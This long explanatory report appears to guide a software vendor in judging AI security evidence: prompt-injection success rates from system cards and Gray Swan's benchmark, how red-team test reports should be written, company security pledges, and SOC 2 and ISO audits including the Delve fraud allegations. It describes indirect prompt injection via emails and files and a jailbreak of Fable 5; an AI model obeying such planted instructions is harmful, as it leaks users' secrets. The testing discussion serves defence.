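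The model that a customer selects isn't always the one that answers. When Anthropic's general safety filters flag a request as possible hacking, they can pass it to the older Opus 4.8. In the stronger coding test, this happened to about 64% of requests. All the successful attacks were on Opus 4.8, and none were among the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. This is a good result for Fable 5.1, although the filters did not choose those requests at random. Customers use the product with this fallback, so the overall attack success rate is the one that matters to them.

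OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 come from its own tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that an update on 3 August put the success rate of GPT-Red's direct attacks on the Sol version at about 0.05%. In a direct attack, the user tries to override the vendor's instructions. Indirect attacks, which arrive in emails, web pages or files, had average success rates of 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. Pellmore should look at the indirect figure, which for Sol is about 75 times the direct one. Both figures measure the share of attack attempts that succeeded in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability that a customer will suffer a breach.

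OpenAI's 3.77% is not meaningfully comparable with any of Anthropic's percentages, because the scenarios, attackers and safeguards all differ. Sometimes the direction of the scale also differs. VentureBeat noted that OpenAI's card for the earlier GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on connectors (links to outside services) and gave a robustness score, in which higher is better.

Gray Swan's mixed benchmark comes closest to a fair comparison across companies. Gray Swan developed it with the UK's AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and several model developers. The 1,804 attacks come from public competitions and were selected because they worked on several models. An attacker given 15 attempts had a 1.0% chance of succeeding against Fable 5.1 and a 4.8% chance against Opus 5. The lowest rate for another company's model was 9.2%, for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash,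 and most of the others fell between 24% and 53%.

One reason for caution is that Anthropic published this comparison and decided which models to include. It left out models that contestants had attacked in the competitions, since the attacks would be unfairly well suited to them. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without injection filters, while other companies' public services may have had them. Gaps as large as those between 1% and 24% probably reflect a real difference in resistance to these attacks, but the reversal between Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 is a good reason not to assume that the order would stay the same against a stronger attacker.

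Results for the same model can also change from one card to the next. At its release, Opus 5 had a rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark, according to The Decoder. The 4.8% in the September card probably reflects a harder mix of attacks, since Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report by then. Models also change quickly. By November Anthropic had released Fable 5.2, and a customer who moves to it can't apply the old percentages to it. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the new model's system card, which has a new section on prompt injection.

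### What a usable test report contains

A customer needs enough detail to tell whether a test result applies to the product it is buying. The right-hand column shows what Pellmore might write after a hypothetical test.

| Item | Too vague | Usable |
|---|---|---|
| System version | "Our AI assistant" | Assistant 3.2, the exact model version behind it, and any fallback model; tested 2–20 November |
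| Configuration | "Standard settings" | Automatic sending off, recipient rule on, injection filter on, standing instructions of 1 November |
| Attacker's resources | "Expert testers" | Two outside testers for 15 days, with a paid account but no source code; 200 attempts at each of 40 goals |
| Failures found | "No critical issues" | Testers reached 3 goals in 11 of 8,000 attempts; each time, a planted secret appeared in a draft |
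| Fixes retested | "All issues resolved" | Two fixed, with no success in 500 new attacks on each; one still open |

Whether an attack on a model worked can depend on which model produced the output. When a researcher reported getting around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic replied that Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs, according to SecurityWeek. Testers can avoid this kind of dispute by recording which model produced each output.

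Configuration errors are easy to miss. Gray Swan discovered that in tests for earlier system cards, runs labelled "without thinking" had let the newer Claude models reason before answering, because a default setting had changed unnoticed. Pellmore also has to find out whether the developer's injection filters come with the model it rents. Anthropic uses them in many of its own products, but a vendor that builds its own software on a model may not get them automatically. In that case, the rates with filters off are more relevant.

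The number of attempts is hard to interpret without knowing the attacker's skill, knowledge and starting access. Failure to break in is stronger evidence of security if the testers had source code or a stolen password than if they were outsiders with a week and a free account. The report should also give both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of goals reached, because eleven successes that all reach the same goal suggest a single hole to repair, whereas successes spread across eleven goals suggest a general weakness. Severity also matters. Anthropic checked its successful browsing attacks by hand and found that all were in low-severity scenarios.

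Repeating the original attack after a fix shows only that the company has blocked that particular attack, so testers need to write new variations. A jailbreak (a technique for getting a model to ignore its safety rules) led the US government to restrict exports of Fable 5. Anthropic then added a filter that blocks the technique "in over 99% of cases", according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). This figure is far more useful than the word "fixed", but readers also need to know how many variations the testers tried and whether they could adapt their attacks to the new filter. If close to 1% of attempts still get through, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has nearly a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

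A retest should also count false alarms. If Pellmore's new filter blocks ordinary customer emails too, somebody will eventually turn it off, and the product in use will no longer be the one that was tested.

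## How company commitments compare with recorded practice

A test report like Pellmore's covers one product over a few weeks. AI companies have also made broad security promises to governments. Researchers have compared those promises with what the companies published and, in one case, with how the companies responded when somebody reported a flaw.

### What companies promised the White House in 2023

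In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*. Two of the eight commitments concern security. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

In one commitment, which covers unreleased model weights, signatories promised to work on "limiting access to model weights to those whose job function requires it", run a "robust insider threat detection program", and store the weights in an "appropriately secure environment". In the other, they promised to encourage outsiders to report weaknesses. They could offer bounties (payments for reporting a flaw), contests or prizes, or add AI systems to an existing bounty programme.

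It would be hard to tell whether a company had broken these promises. Nobody defined "robust" or "appropriately secure", and the two security commitments set no deadline and don't require companies to publish anything about their progress. The commitments also apply only to models more powerful than the best one the company already has, so a developer could secure a less powerful new model badly without breaking them. The companies promised little more about customers' data than to advance privacy.

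### Sixteen companies and 480 scores

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase in the original text. They scored 16 companies on each indicator, giving 480 scores. They used only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, excluding leaks and press reports. Two researchers independently scored every item, with a source and a quotation for each. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (76%), and the whole team settled the rest.

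Scores averaged 52%, ranging from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. The top six companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers. Some figures differ within the paper. The main text puts Anthropic and Microsoft level with OpenAI at 83%, but the item-by-item results give Anthropic 80% and Microsoft 73%.

Weight security had the lowest average of the eight commitments, at 17%. Eleven companies scored zero on it, and none met all three indicators:

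- The company has security controls specifically for model weights. Good cloud security in general doesn't count.
- The company has a programme to detect insider threats to its models or AI services.
- Only staff whose role requires it can get at the weights. Limits on access to data or code don't count.

Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, is an example of how strict the scoring was. The researchers gave it zero on the first indicator because it mentioned SOC 2, an accounting firm's report on a service company's controls, but gave no details about weights. They also gave it zero on insider threats because they found nothing on the subject. On access, Cohere said that only employees who needed cloud infrastructure and other sensitive tools for their role could use them. The researchers scored this zero too, because securing the infrastructure isn't the same as securing the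 weights.

That last zero seems harsh, since Cohere's weights probably sit on that infrastructure. Google got the point for access, although the reason recorded for its score, that only necessary personnel have access for business purposes, doesn't mention weights. A difference of one indicator is therefore a weak basis for comparing two companies, especially when one indicator is worth 33 percentage points.

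Palantir's scores are inconsistent. The company's own table gives it all three weight-security points by default because it doesn't develop frontier models, but the overall results count it as zero. With those points, the average would still be poor at 23%, and ten companies would have zero.

### What a zero means, and what a one means

Wang and colleagues say the study's main limit is that a zero means only that their search found insufficient public evidence, so the company may have the practice without disclosing it. For example, OpenAI scored zero for insider threat detection, but the source listed beside that score is a 2024 article titled "OpenAI is Hiring Someone to Investigate its Own Employees". OpenAI was evidently doing something about insiders, whether or not it had published enough to earn the point.

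Meta, IBM and Stability AI also had less to protect, because they had already let anyone download the weights of the models the study scored. The commitment still covered those weights before release, but a thief would have gained only an early copy.

A score of one is weak evidence too, because it rests on the company's own description. Anthropic earned its point for weight security partly by writing that it was putting two-person controls in place, which doesn't show that the controls ever blocked anyone. Meta wrote that it intended to detect insider threats, but got a zero because it gave no sign of having started. The difference between the scores is reasonable, but neither company had shown an outsider a working control.

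The researchers accept that some secrecy is justified. But they point out that at least one company had met each of the three indicators, so the others could probably disclose as much without helping thieves.

The study is best read as a measure of what the public could find out at the end of 2024. Some companies, especially Anthropic, have since published more about weight security, so the 17% is not a reliable measure of the industry's defences today.

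### A review that sent test reports

In February 2024, a reviewer acting in a personal capacity tested how the 15 companies that had by then signed the White House commitments handled reports of security flaws. He looked up how each company said it received reports, sent in test reports, and scored the results out of 20. He covered both ordinary software flaws and model vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks, and scored Google DeepMind separately from Google.

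A company could score 17 points just by listing an email address and answering the messages sent to it. Only Google, Nvidia, Google DeepMind and Microsoft scored higher. The reviewer could find every company's press contact within minutes, so they were clearly able to publish a working address. The companies handled software flaws better than model flaws, and did best when one process covered both.

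The next table sets these scores beside those from Wang and colleagues. "Bounties on paper" is their score for the commitment on outside reporting.

| Company | All 30 indicators | Weight security | Bounties on paper | Reporting in practice, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 67% | 100% | 12 |
| Anthropic | 80% | 67% | 100% | 13 |
| Google | 77% | 33% | 50% | 20 (Google DeepMind: 18) |
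| Microsoft | 73% | 67% | 100% | 18 |
| Amazon | 67% | 33% | 50% | 6 |
| Meta | 67% | 0% | 50% | 14 |
| IBM | 53% | 0% | 0% | 5 |
| Nvidia | 50% | 0% | 0% | 20 |
| Salesforce | 47% | 0% | 0% | 9 |
| Cohere | 43% | 0% | 0% | 12 |
| Adobe | 37% | 0% | 50% | 6 |
| Inflection | 37% | 0% | 50% | 16 |
| Palantir | 37% | 0% | 0% | 5 |
| Scale AI | 37% | 0% | 0% | 4 |
| Stability AI | 37% | 0% | 0% | 1 |
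| Apple | 13% | 0% | 0% | Not yet a signatory |

OpenAI had full marks on paper and Nvidia had zero, but in practice Nvidia had full marks and OpenAI had 12 out of 20. These scores can all be correct because the two assessments used different criteria. The White House commitment called for bounties or something similar, and Wang and colleagues found none at Nvidia. The reviewer was also checking companies' promises to the UK government, which had asked for working reporting channels, and he found Nvidia's exceptionally clear. Someone who finds a flaw in a product needs a working channel more than a bounty.

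I expect that a test message is better evidence of whether a company answers reports than any number of policy documents. But this was one person's test in one month, and a company may have changed its process the week after. A reply also doesn't show that anybody fixed the flaw.

Sending test messages works as a method because reporting channels are open to the public. Nobody can test the security of model weights in the same way without the company's permission, because the test would be an attempt to steal them.

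### The Seoul commitments and the newest AI Safety Index

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They agreed to develop safety frameworks, documents that set out how a company will assess and manage severe risks from its models. The signatories included Mistral, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai, none of which had signed the White House commitments.

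The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, assessed nine companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Its staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 under 37 indicators in six areas, and seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew. The staff also sent each company 35 questions, and five companies answered. xAI was among the four that did not, for the first time since the index began.

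| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Signed in Seoul | Answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | Yes, as Google | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- | Yes | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- | No | No |
| xAI | F | D- | D | Yes | No |
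| DeepSeek | F | F | F | No | No |
| Mistral | F | F | F | Yes | No |

Five of the seven Seoul signatories in the table have published frameworks. Two years after the summit, the index's recommendations for Z.ai and Mistral still included publishing one. Z.ai got the same framework grade as Alibaba Cloud, and Mistral the same as DeepSeek, though Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had signed nothing in Seoul. Signing seems to have made no publicly visible difference at Z.ai and Mistral.

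Publishing a framework is one of the easier commitments to monitor because anyone can check it, but it is harder to judge whether the framework would restrain the company. According to the index, the published frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits, or a clear statement of who decides. The reviewers also criticized Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping earlier pledges to pause. In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Axios took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

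None of these grades measures how well a company protects its weights. The Future of Life Institute says it can't assess this because companies rarely disclose the information. Its indicators closest to security cover bug bounties, within risk assessment, and user privacy, within another area. It also has to assume that companies' official reports are true. A buyer would be mistaken to read Anthropic's C+ or Mistral's F as a security grade.

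The grades also depend partly on cooperation. Answering the institute's questions is one of the 37 indicators, and companies that answer can supply evidence that is not otherwise public. xAI did not answer, which may partly explain its fall from fourth place to seventh, although the reviewers also found no sign of a meaningful safety team there.

### What the transparency index adds

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), asks more about security. Among its 100 indicators are whether a developer discloses:

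- how it prevents theft of its weights
- a public bug bounty that covers the model
- a process for outsiders to report flaws
- its policy on legal action against researchers who test in good faith
- major security incidents involving the model
- how long it keeps data and when it deletes it

The researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven of them wrote their own reports for the index. The researchers assembled the information on the other six, including Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek, with some help from AI agents whose findings they checked by hand. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher, so part of each score reflects the effort a company put into answering.

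IBM scored highest on the transparency index, with 95 out of 100, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 each. IBM had scored zero for weight security in the study of the White House commitments. The two results cover different models and dates, and only a few of the index's 100 indicators deal with security. A company that fully described its poor security would rightly score well on a transparency index, because the index measures disclosure.

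Anthropic's bug bounty results show how much a score can depend on an indicator's wording. Wan and colleagues found that Anthropic disclosed enough on every indicator where OpenAI did, except bug bounties and data retention. Anthropic had received full marks in the White House study for an invitation-only bounty programme. The transparency index requires a public one, which is probably why Anthropic did not earn the point. The difference matters to a researcher who finds a flaw in Claude but has no invitation.

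Data retention matters more to a vendor like Pellmore, which needs the developer's deletion rules before it can promise anything to its own customers. Anthropic now publishes such rules. Either they fell short of what the index required in 2025 or the researchers missed something. Researchers are more likely to miss something when a company doesn't write its own report.

### A pledge with numbers in it

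CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge* contains more measurable promises. It asks makers of business software in general to make a good-faith effort towards seven goals within a year. The Record's *These major software firms took CISA's secure-by-design pledge* lists them: wider use of multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password), no default passwords, the removal of whole categories of flaws, faster installation of security updates, a policy on reporting flaws, fuller public records of flaws, and more information for customers about break-ins.

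For several goals, CISA suggests figures a company could publish, such as the share of administrators who use multi-factor authentication, the number of products that still have default passwords, and the share of customers on each version of a product. Counts of known flaws need more careful interpretation, since CISA warns that they may rise at first when a company puts more effort into security.

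The goal on reporting flaws is the easiest to check. Within a year of signing, a company should publish a policy that allows the public to test its products, promises no legal action against people who follow it in good faith, gives a clear way to send reports, and lets people publish what they find. Anyone can read the policy and see whether it meets these four conditions. To check the White House promise to encourage the "responsible disclosure of weaknesses", a reader would first have to decide what counts as encouragement.

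The rest of the pledge is less strict. A company may choose which products to start with and how to show its progress. The pledge isn't legally binding, and CISA neither enforces nor verifies it. Officials won't remove signatories that fall behind, for reasons covered in an interview in The Record, so a company's name on the list shows only that it signed.

The pledge began with 68 companies, and CISA later counted more than 250. Six months in, signatories told The Record that they had made significant improvements. One version of CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* links to reports from ten companies. The page is incomplete, since it omits Google, whose work under the pledge CISA has praised. Still, customers of the other 240 or so companies would have to look elsewhere for evidence of progress, and might find none.

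Some of the ten made claims that a customer can test without help from CISA. Snowflake, which stores and analyses companies' data, announced that it would block password-only logins by November 2025. If a customer could still log in with only a password that December, Snowflake missed its date.

It is much harder to tell whether the pledge caused any of these changes. Jack Cable of CISA told The Record that the pledge was helping companies make small improvements faster. He may be right, but a company that already planned to require multi-factor authentication had an incentive to sign and then report that plan as progress. Nothing CISA has published about the pledge compares signatories with similar companies that didn't sign.

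### Rewriting a vague commitment

A few additions could make the White House promise to limit access to weights "to those whose job function requires it" checkable. As written, the promise lets the company decide whose job requires access. The company could give 2,000 engineers access, declare that they all need it, and still keep the promise. The figures below are only examples.

| Missing from the original | Rewritten promise | What would show a breach |
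|---|---|---|
| A limit | At most 40 people and 10 automated accounts can read the weights of any unreleased model, including people at contractors and cloud companies | A 41st person with access |
| A start date and an expiry | From 1 March 2027, each permission ends after 90 days unless a named manager renews it in writing | A permission that is 91 days old and has no renewal |
| A public report | By 31 January each year, the company publishes the highest number of people and accounts that had access, and the number of exceptions it made | No report on 1 February |
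| An outside check | Twice a year, on dates of its own choosing, an outside assessor compares the list of permitted accounts with what the systems actually allow, and publishes the result | An account that can read the weights but isn't on the list |

The public could check only the third row without help. The other rows depend on the assessor, but they leave much less to interpretation than the original wording does. Two assessors could easily disagree about whether 2,000 engineers need access, but they should agree that a count of 41 exceeds a limit of 40.

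The rewritten promise still leaves out a lot. Any of the 40 people could steal the weights, and a company could set the limit so high that it never has to remove anyone. But customers could at least see the limit and compare it with a competitor's. The promise also makes no sense for a company that doesn't train its own models, so Wang and colleagues recommend writing commitments for particular kinds of company.

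Companies have an obvious motive to prefer vague commitments. A developer that promises to limit access to 40 people and then admits to 43 has publicly broken its word and ends up in the news, while a competitor that never promised a number can give 2,000 people access without breaking a commitment. A government that wants precise commitments would therefore do better to ask every frontier developer to sign the same wording, including the definition of who has access, than to let each company write its own.

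## Certificates and audit reports: what they test and how they fail

Only an assessor who can see the company's records can check most of the rewritten promise about access to weights. Accountants and certification bodies already examine the ordinary security of most large AI companies, and business customers routinely ask for the resulting certificates and reports before signing a contract. These differ widely in what the examiner looked at, and few involve any test of a model.

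### Who issues what

American customers most often ask for a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) report. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) wrote the criteria, and state law allows only licensed accountants to sign the reports. The auditor examines a service company's controls in up to five categories: security, availability, processing integrity (whether the system handles data completely and correctly), confidentiality and privacy. The company chooses the categories, so two vendors with SOC 2 reports may have had very different examinations.

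For a Type 1 report, the auditor judges whether the controls were suitably designed on one date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. A company that switched on two-person approval yesterday could get a clean Type 1 report today, so customers who care whether controls work in practice need a Type 2 report.

There is no SOC 2 certificate, though vendors like to call themselves "SOC 2 certified". Amy Pawlicki, an AICPA vice president, explains in the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* that the auditor gives an opinion, with the same level of assurance as in an audit of financial statements. The useful information is in the report, which describes the controls and what the auditor found, and a badge on a website includes neither.

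ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and companies can be certified against it. It covers who is responsible for security, how the company finds risks, and how it decides what to do about them. An auditor from a certification body checks the whole system every three years and does a smaller check each year in between. The standard lists 93 possible controls, and the company writes down which ones it uses and why it left out the rest. Customers usually see a short certificate that gives the scope, but they rarely see the auditor's findings.

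ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, applies the same approach to AI. The auditor checks, for example, whether the company assesses how its AI could affect people and has a procedure for testing its systems. The auditor doesn't attack the model. In principle, a vendor could keep its certificate while selling an assistant that often obeys hidden instructions, as long as it had measured the problem and followed its own procedure in deciding to accept it.

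The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, launched STAR for AI in 2025. It uses the group's AI Controls Matrix, a list of 243 control objectives in 18 areas, several of which deal with models and training data. At level 1, a company publishes its answers to a questionnaire about these controls. No independent party checks the answers, but they are specific enough that outsiders can hold the company to them. Level 2 adds an outside audit against ISO/IEC 42001.

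AIUC-1 comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also arranges insurance for AI agents. It is the only one of these schemes that regularly tests how the AI behaves. At least every three months, testers try to make the agent leak data, produce harmful answers or misuse its tools. An insurer has reason to want honest tests because failures cost it money, but the company also gains when more vendors get certified. AIUC-1 has a partnership with the AICPA, but a vendor can hold an AIUC-1 certificate without a SOC 2 report, or the reverse.

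| Document | What the examiner looks at | Examiner | How often | Does anyone test the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 1 | Design of controls on one date | Licensed accounting firm | Usually once, before a Type 2 | No |
| SOC 2 Type 2 | Design and operation of controls over a period | Licensed accounting firm | Usually every year | Not normally |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Management of information security | Certification body | Every three years, with yearly checks | No |
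| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management of AI | Certification body | Every three years, with yearly checks | No, but the auditor checks the company's testing procedure |
| STAR for AI, level 1 | Answers to a questionnaire | The company itself | Every year | No |
| STAR for AI, level 2 | The same answers, plus management of AI | Certification body | As for ISO/IEC 42001 | No |
| AIUC-1 | An AI agent and the controls around it | Outside auditor and testers | Every year, with tests at least quarterly | Yes, as part of the agent |

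### What the leading AI companies hold

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon all have SOC 2 Type 2 reports and ISO/IEC 27001 certificates for their main business services. Amazon announced an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in November 2024 for four services, including Bedrock, which sells access to models from several developers. Anthropic announced an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025. Google and Microsoft have also obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, for products that include Gemini in Google's office software and Microsoft 365 Copilot. ElevenLabs, which sells AI voices and voice agents, was an early holder of an AIUC-1 certificate. Buyers can check whether a vendor has a STAR for AI entry in the Cloud Security Alliance's public register.

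A certificate or audit report covers only the services it names. A SOC 2 report on a developer's API may not cover its consumer chatbot or the research machines that staff use to train unreleased models.

A company can have serious weaknesses even if it holds a certificate with a broad scope. Anthropic held its certificates while conceding that it couldn't yet stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable states. Nobody misled anyone, because none of these schemes requires a company to withstand an attack by an intelligence service.

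### A Type 2 examination, step by step

Suppose Pellmore wants a Type 2 report for the year ending 30 September. One of its controls requires a manager to approve each request for access to customers' mailboxes before an administrator grants it.

1. Pellmore decides the scope. It includes the live email service, under security and confidentiality, and leaves out the developer that hosts its main model.
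2. Pellmore writes a description of the system, lists its controls, and signs a statement that the description is accurate.
3. The auditor works out what could go wrong at Pellmore in particular, then designs the tests. Pellmore may suggest controls, but the tests and conclusions have to be the auditor's own.
4. The auditor asks for a complete list of the year's access requests. To make sure that nobody has trimmed it, the auditor might watch an employee run the search, or compare the list with another record.
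5. The auditor picks a sample, perhaps 25 of 1,000 requests, and checks in each case whether the right manager approved the request before the access began.
6. The auditor records every failure, called an exception. Pellmore may add a written response, and the auditor decides whether the control still did its job overall.
7. The auditor signs an opinion. A clean opinion is called unqualified. In a qualified opinion, the auditor accepts most of the company's claims but names a significant problem. An adverse opinion means that the problems are widespread, and an auditor who couldn't get enough evidence gives no opinion at all.

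Auditors gather evidence mainly by asking staff, watching them work, inspecting records, or carrying out the control again themselves. Asking is the weakest method because a manager may honestly believe that administrators follow an approval rule when they actually ignore it. A good auditor would also log in as an ordinary employee and try to open a mailbox that the employee doesn't have permission to open.

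The finished report starts with the auditor's opinion, followed by Pellmore's signed statement, its description of the system, and a long table of controls, tests and results. Companies often add a final section, which the auditor's opinion doesn't cover, for other information such as their responses to exceptions.

### What 25 clean approvals show

Suppose the auditor finds no exceptions in the sample of 25. If p is the share of all approvals that broke the rule, the same method as for failed attacks gives its upper bound at 95% confidence:

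p = 1 − 0.05^(1/25) ≈ 11%

A sample of 25 approvals with no exceptions is therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to about 11%, or about 110 of Pellmore's 1,000 approvals. With 60 approvals and no exceptions, the upper limit falls to about 5%. If the auditor finds one exception in a sample of 25, the limit is nearly 18%.

| True share of bad approvals | Chance that a sample of 25 looks clean | Chance that a sample of 60 looks clean |
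|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78% | 55% |
| 2% | 60% | 30% |
| 5% | 28% | 5% |
| 10% | 7% | 0.2% |

If somebody switched the approval rule off for one week, and requests were spread evenly over the year, about 2% of them would skip the check. An auditor who sampled 25 requests would miss the lapse about 60% of the time.

The 11% is the highest failure rate the sample can't rule out, not an estimate of how often Pellmore fails. The auditor also has other evidence, such as the settings of the approval software, and the true rate may well be close to zero. An occasional failure does little harm for many controls, as when 1 in 50 employees finishes the annual security course late. Controls on access to model weights are different because a thief needs only one improper approval.

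When the records are digital, an auditor can improve on sampling by using a short program to compare all 1,000 approvals with the times when access began. This takes little more work than checking 25 by hand. A customer with a lot at stake should ask the auditor to do this for the most important controls.

A larger sample doesn't help if the list it is drawn from is incomplete. If an administrator gives a friend access without filing a request, the auditor could check every request on the list and find no fault. To catch this, the auditor has to start from the accounts that can open mailboxes today and look for each one's approval.

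### Fast reports and the pressure to sign them

A proper examination is slow and fairly expensive, so dozens of vendors now sell software that speeds it up by connecting to a company's systems and collecting evidence automatically. *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility* (Journal of Accountancy, February 2026) reports that auditors like having a live feed of records instead of dozens of screenshots. But it also reports that some vendors promise "compliance" within weeks or even hours, and that because most vendors aren't accounting firms, they send customers to a network of firms, often small ones, that can sign the reports.

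Several members of the AICPA's working group on SOC 2 described the results in that article. One complained of reports that differ only in the client's logo. Another warned that firms ignoring the standards risk being reported to their state's licensing board. These members compete with the cheap firms, so they have a commercial reason to complain, but they are well placed to see what those firms produce.

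An auditor always has some conflict of interest, because the company under examination pays the bill. A software vendor that supplies most of the auditor's clients makes it worse. An auditor who upsets one client loses one fee, but an auditor who upsets the vendor may lose hundreds. The Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements*, from April 2026, lists contract terms that can threaten an auditor's independence:

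- The software vendor sells the examination as part of a package and sets the auditor's fee.
- The vendor fixes the deadline, whatever the auditor finds.
- The auditor has to pay the vendor to see evidence.
- The auditor and vendor promise not to criticise each other, which could stop the auditor from telling the client about a problem.

According to the same article, the AICPA's code may prohibit advertising that guarantees an outcome, such as a "100% pass rate". If the threats to independence are serious and no safeguard removes them, the auditor must decline the work. However, KPMG points out in its advice to companies choosing an auditor that the company being examined is the one left with a report nobody trusts.

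### The allegations against Delve

Delve, a start-up founded in 2023, sold compliance software and advertised AI that would make compliance much faster. It joined the accelerator Y Combinator and reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026).

In December 2025, an anonymous sender emailed hundreds of Delve's customers to say that a spreadsheet linking to their draft audit reports had been open to the public. Delve confirmed the exposure. In an email that its accuser later reproduced, the company blamed human error, said that it had closed access, and assured customers that their reports were valid.

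In the March 2026 post *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026) alleges that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions before any auditor had seen the evidence, and that audit firms signed them without real checks. DeepDelver also alleges that Delve supplied ready-made evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place. The author is anonymous and claims to work for a former Delve customer and to have compared notes with others.

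DeepDelver admits that their company accepted policies it knew were inaccurate because rewriting them would have taken too long, then stayed silent when those policies led to false answers on a customer's security questionnaire. This admission makes the account more believable in one way, since few people invent a story in which they behave badly. But the company's conduct also gives DeepDelver a motive to blame Delve.

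The post links to the leaked files, so readers can check some of its claims themselves. DeepDelver counted 494 SOC 2 reports in the files, 259 of which were Type 2, and searched the reports for repeated text.

| What DeepDelver reports finding | Possible innocent explanation | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| 493 of 494 reports share a sentence about security software on laptops | Customers adopted a standard set of controls | Fairly well |
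| Drafts contain nonsense that someone typed while testing, such as "sdf" | Staff were testing software that fills in a template | Well, but it confirms that Delve generated the drafts automatically |
| Some drafts contain test results and the auditor's conclusion before the customer has described its system | The auditor would rewrite the draft later | Poorly, if the final reports match the drafts, as DeepDelver says they do |
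| All 259 Type 2 reports state that the company had no security incident, no significant change in key staff and no departing customer | These were small companies over short periods | Very poorly |

The last row is the strongest evidence, because standard controls can explain why auditors ran the same tests but not why the same events didn't happen at any company. If each start-up independently had a 95% chance of keeping all its customers during the period, the chance that all 259 did so would be about 1 in 600,000. Even at 99% each, the chance would be only 7%, before considering the incidents and staff changes.

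The reports' wording supports the same conclusion. According to DeepDelver, every report omits the same word in its statement about incidents ("because there no security incidents"). Every report also has a control requiring insurance against cyberattacks, followed by a conclusion that the auditor couldn't test it because no attack had occurred. An auditor could have tested that control by reading the insurance policy.

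If the files are genuine, somebody very likely copied conclusions that an auditor should have reached separately for each company. The files don't show who decided to do this, whether the audit firms did any testing that the text doesn't mention, or how secure the customers were. The audit firms' working papers could show whether they did such testing, but getting them would probably take an investigator with legal powers.

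### How Delve replied

In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, Delve denied issuing reports, saying that its software organises the evidence and that licensed auditors then independently test the controls and issue the final report. It called overlapping language "expected" because most customers use a fixed set of controls, and said the board minutes and policies were templates that customers were supposed to edit.

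This reasonably answers the complaint about shared wording, but it doesn't explain how 259 companies all had the same uneventful period. In Delve's own account, the draft report also comes before the auditor's tests. That order is harmless only if the draft contains the company's description of itself and none of the auditor's results.

Delve's chief executive took a different tone soon afterwards in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, admitting that Delve had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". The chief executive said the company was removing some audit firms from its network, stopping any automation that interacted with audits, and offering all active customers a free new audit and penetration test. The chief executive also accused DeepDelver of fabricating claims and taking data out of context, and blamed a cyberattacker who had allegedly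 bought Delve's product under false pretences and copied its audit-tracking spreadsheet.

The accusation of theft may be true, but it suggests that at least the spreadsheet is authentic, since the attacker could hardly have stolen a document that Delve didn't have. The offer of new audits is harder to interpret, because a company fully confident in its old reports would have less reason to make it, but it was also a sensible way to keep worried customers.

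### Y Combinator, LiteLLM and the lawsuit

Y Combinator removed Delve from its public directory, and Delve's chief operating officer confirmed that the two had "parted ways", according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Embattled startup Delve has ‘parted ways’ with Y Combinator*. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that several well-known customers announced they were moving to competitors. These decisions show that people who dealt with Delve wanted distance from it, but don't establish that the allegations are true.

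One customer, LiteLLM, got its SOC 2 and ISO 27001 documents through Delve, according to *Sued, Breached, and Betrayed*, a blog post by Captain Compliance, which sells compliance products itself. LiteLLM has since moved to Vanta, a Delve competitor, according to Simplify's *Delve Technologies*. TechCrunch's *Another customer of troubled startup Delve suffered a big security incident* confirmed that Delve also handled the security certifications of Context AI, which disclosed its own security incident that spring.

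Two incidents among more than 1,700 customers do little to show that bad audits were the cause. A SOC 2 auditor tests a company's listed controls against fairly general criteria, so even an excellent auditor might have missed the unpinned scanner that let LiteLLM's attackers in. The more defensible complaint is that customers who took the documents as a sign of careful security may have had no basis for doing so.

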